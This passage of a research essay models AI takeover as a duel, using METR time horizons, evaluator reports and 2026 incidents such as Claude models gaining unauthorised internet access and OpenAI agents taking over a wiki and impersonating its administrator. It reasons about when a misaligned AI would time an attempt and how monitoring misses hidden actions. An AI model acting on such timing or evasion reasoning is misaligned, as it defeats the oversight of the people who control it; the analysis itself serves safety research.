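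Enforcing the deal is harder than agreeing on it. Agent-4 and Deep-2 cooperate at first because neither can seize power alone. For the three-way deal, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing for several months. Meanwhile, the AIs design a new system, Consensus-1, to run on most of the world's chips and uphold the agreement. Until Consensus-1 is ready, the treaty could collapse and the two misaligned AIs could return to their takeover plan. If AIs could bind themselves in this way, the rivalry that produces early takeover attempts in a duel would largely disappear.

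The AI Futures Project's own members have doubts about the scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo finds the sequence of events a bit too fast and too optimistic, and thinks the United States might have kept racing and won, or a world war might have followed. The scenario's author finds it hard to say whether the deal would hold, and followed the branch in which it does largely because that branch was easier to model. The scenario therefore supports including bargaining in a model of takeover more than it supports the claim that bargaining would succeed.

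In a reply published with the scenario by the AI Futures Project, one reader points out that to get good terms, Agent-4 and Deep-2 have to convince Elara-3 that they can do as much damage as they claim. But they have been hiding their weapons programmes, and any proof they offered would help the other side find and destroy those weapons. Players in a classic duel don't face this dilemma, because each already knows how well the other can shoot.

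## Evidence on success curves, visibility and timing behaviour

Nobody has measured an AI's chance of taking over, and no safe experiment could measure it directly. Researchers have instead measured related things, such as the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and have documented what some systems did when they reached the open internet during tests. Using these findings to set a number in a duel model always requires further inference.

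### How fast capability grows

The best-known measure of AI progress is the 50% time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled people to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that gives the agent's probability of success for tasks that take people a given time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this probability is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can work unattended.

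*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. In 2025, METR reported a slower long-run trend, with a doubling every six or seven months.

AI systems now contribute to this pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study of Anthropic, which found capabilities advancing about twice as fast (uncertainty range roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. AI systems doing research probably account for most of the speed-up. The duel models take each player's success curve as given, but a misaligned AI that helps develop its successors could influence the curve.

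The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's calculation while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's own error bars are also wide. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20 hours.

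Equal multiples in task length don't represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for the AIs than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

### Why task length is not a probability of takeover

One could treat a takeover as a single very long task and estimate its success probability from METR's curve. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced time horizons, found that the horizon for 80% success is roughly five times shorter than the one for 50%. An agent with 1:1 odds of success on a task would therefore have about 4:1 odds on a task five times shorter. The table extends this pattern to much longer tasks, with a horizon that starts at 27 hours in November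 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months.

| Assumed length of a takeover, in skilled human work | November 2026 | One year later | Two years later | Three years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 17% | 60% | 92% | 99% |
| 1 year | 2% | 15% | 57% | 91% |
| 10 years | 0.3% | 2% | 15% | 57% |
| 100 years | 0.05% | 0.3% | 2% | 15% |

These figures show how much the date of an attempt depends on the amount of skilled work a takeover is equivalent to, which nobody knows. They are not forecasts. Two equal AIs whose failures are visible, and whose chances of success eventually rise to certainty, would wait until each had a 50% chance. They would reach it in about nine months if a takeover were like a month of skilled work, and in nearly three years if it were like ten years of work. Each tenfold change in the assumed amount of work moves the date by about a year, whereas an error of a factor of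 2.3 in the time horizon moves it by only about four months.

Every row of the table also rises towards 100%, because the tasks stay the same while the AIs improve. Human defenders would change the task, so we can't use time horizons to estimate the ceiling M, which sets the threshold when defences improve.

A takeover would also differ in kind from METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. An AI attempting a takeover would have to predict what people would notice and how they would respond, usually without a chance to practise. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found much lower performance on messier, less structured work. In its January note, METR also reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that required an AI to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

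METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. So weak judgment may delay a capable takeover attempt without preventing one.

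The gap between tests and ordinary work may be large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If real-world horizons also doubled every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 would mean a delay of about 18 months. Naam argues that real-world horizons grow more slowly and that the gap is widening, which would make the real success curve rise later and less steeply.

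Even a correct estimate of 50% would be ambiguous. METR tested GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If takeover plans followed the same pattern, an AI with a 50% chance might have a plan that would nearly always work or one that never would, and might not know which. If closely related AIs had the same blind spots, the earlier totals for independent rivals would be too high.

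### What evaluators conclude about current systems

Researchers can more easily assess whether an AI could escape its developer's control at all. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a rogue deployment, a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust.

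In a June progress report, METR (2026) said that the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running despite a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

These findings suggest that A(t) was low in early 2026 and that METR expected it to rise, but they don't give a value for it, because a rogue deployment is far short of a takeover. They also weaken the assumption of a single all-or-nothing attempt, since an AI might manage a rogue deployment well before it could manage the rest of a takeover.

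METR has also reviewed Anthropic's own assessments. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by Claude Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section of Anthropic's Risk Report and agreed that the risk from later models was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They also thought Anthropic's evidence fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment.

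The October review was fairly lightweight. It was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. METR had much more access to internal data for a second review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

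In a duel model, the reason a risk is rated low matters more than the rating itself. In the earlier formula, C/(C + D), suppose capability C is 1 and defence D is 99, so the AI has a 1% chance of success. If C doubles every 3.6 months, that chance reaches 50% in about two years if D stays the same, but remains at 1% if D doubles just as often. A finding that risk is low because AIs are still too weak fits both cases, so it gives no assurance about the ceiling.

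### Which failures come to light

Several incidents in 2026 show that an AI's unauthorised actions can remain unknown for months. None was a takeover attempt, so they are better evidence about monitoring and disclosure than about what a failed takeover would look like.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. It missed the fourth, from January 2026, because its search had left out a set of transcripts, which staff identified in August while assembling material for METR.

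Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. This turned up the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. The result is reassuring about this kind of accident but is weaker evidence about an AI that was trying to hide, because such an AI might leave fewer traces and a Claude model with the same hidden goal might not report them. Jurkovic and colleagues also inferred, from examples that Anthropic left out of its public report, that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

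The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. At the current rate of progress, time horizons nearly double twice over that period. The reaction factor r rests on the assumption that humans respond before the waiting AI acts, but during a delay this long the AI could become much stronger and make its attempt first.

Sometimes only the developer knows about an incident. In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to collaborate on tasks. Some of them posed as the site's administrator by replacing a Latin letter in the username with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. The incident became public in September 2026, but according to Moody, OpenAI had apparently known about it for many months.

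These cases are only indirect evidence about whether rival AIs would learn of a failure. An AI at another company could not have learned of either incident from the news before it was disclosed. But the wiki was on the open internet, so another AI could have found the agents' messages before the public knew what they were. A large failed takeover would also be harder to keep secret than misbehaviour during a test. A real contest might therefore start as a silent duel and become a noisy one weeks or months after the first failure. An AI that planned to act before then would face the silent duel's problem, while one that could wait longer would face something closer to the noisy duel.

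### How defenders have responded

The incidents also give some evidence of how people react. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had deliberately allowed internet access in an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this was standard in AISI's cybersecurity tests at the time but no longer is. In response to its own incidents, Anthropic notified the affected organisations and expanded its search more than three-thousandfold, among other steps.

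These responses suggest that r is below 1, at least for AIs that would use the same route. But they came after mishaps in testing, and nobody has shown how much harder they made anything else. They were also largely specific to one organisation. OpenAI's apparent delay in disclosing the wiki takeover would have kept r close to 1 at other companies, since they couldn't respond to an incident they hadn't heard about.

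The tests also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally released models, so an AI attempting the same thing through a public product would have faced more obstacles. An AI working inside the company might face different ones, and METR's assessment of rogue deployments is more relevant to that case.

### Do players choose their moment?

People do pre-empt one another in laboratory experiments. In an experiment published in 2010 by the economists Steven Anderson, Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea, participants competed for an investment whose value rose and fell at random. Each had a cost of investing that only they knew, and whoever invested first took the whole gain. Competition sharply lowered the value at which people invested, as the theory predicted, and the participant with the lowest cost usually moved first. This supports the general idea that people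 wait less when they have rivals. It doesn't test the rules for duels, because the investment could not fail, so nobody had to weigh their own chance of missing against a rival's.

The incidents with AI agents look much less strategic. In AISI's evaluation, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 11% to 35%. Overstepping while attempting an assigned task doesn't require a hidden long-term goal, and an AI waiting for a chance to take over would have had good reason to avoid attracting attention.

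A language model usually generates its output partly at random, so the same model can behave differently in the same situation. This could look like a mixed strategy, but the probabilities need not be the ones that would keep a rival from gaining an advantage. Companies also run each model a vast number of times. If a misaligned model misjudged when to act in only one run in a million, a hundred million runs would include about a hundred premature attempts. Humans might see these failures long before the model's chances of success reached any threshold, as long as those runs gave it something to attempt.

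Most runs probably don't give the AI an opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic found four serious incidents in 481 million transcripts, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. The counts cover different kinds of behaviour, but much of the gap must come from opportunity, since AISI had given the model internet access and most of Anthropic's transcripts showed no sign of such access. A long record without a takeover attempt may therefore mean that the AIs had few opportunities.

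METR relied partly on such a record in its March review, writing that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Claude Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This record is good evidence against an AI that acts at the first opportunity but poor evidence against one that waits, because in every duel model, a player below its threshold does nothing. METR also worried that the model might recognise when it was being tested, in which case its behaviour in tests would reveal little about when it would act elsewhere.

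If an AI went from a negligible chance of success to a better than even one in a single generation, there might be no premature attempts to warn anyone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its argument that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. In the silent duel with a late start, two equal AIs both act immediately if their chances of success are already better than even when the duel begins.
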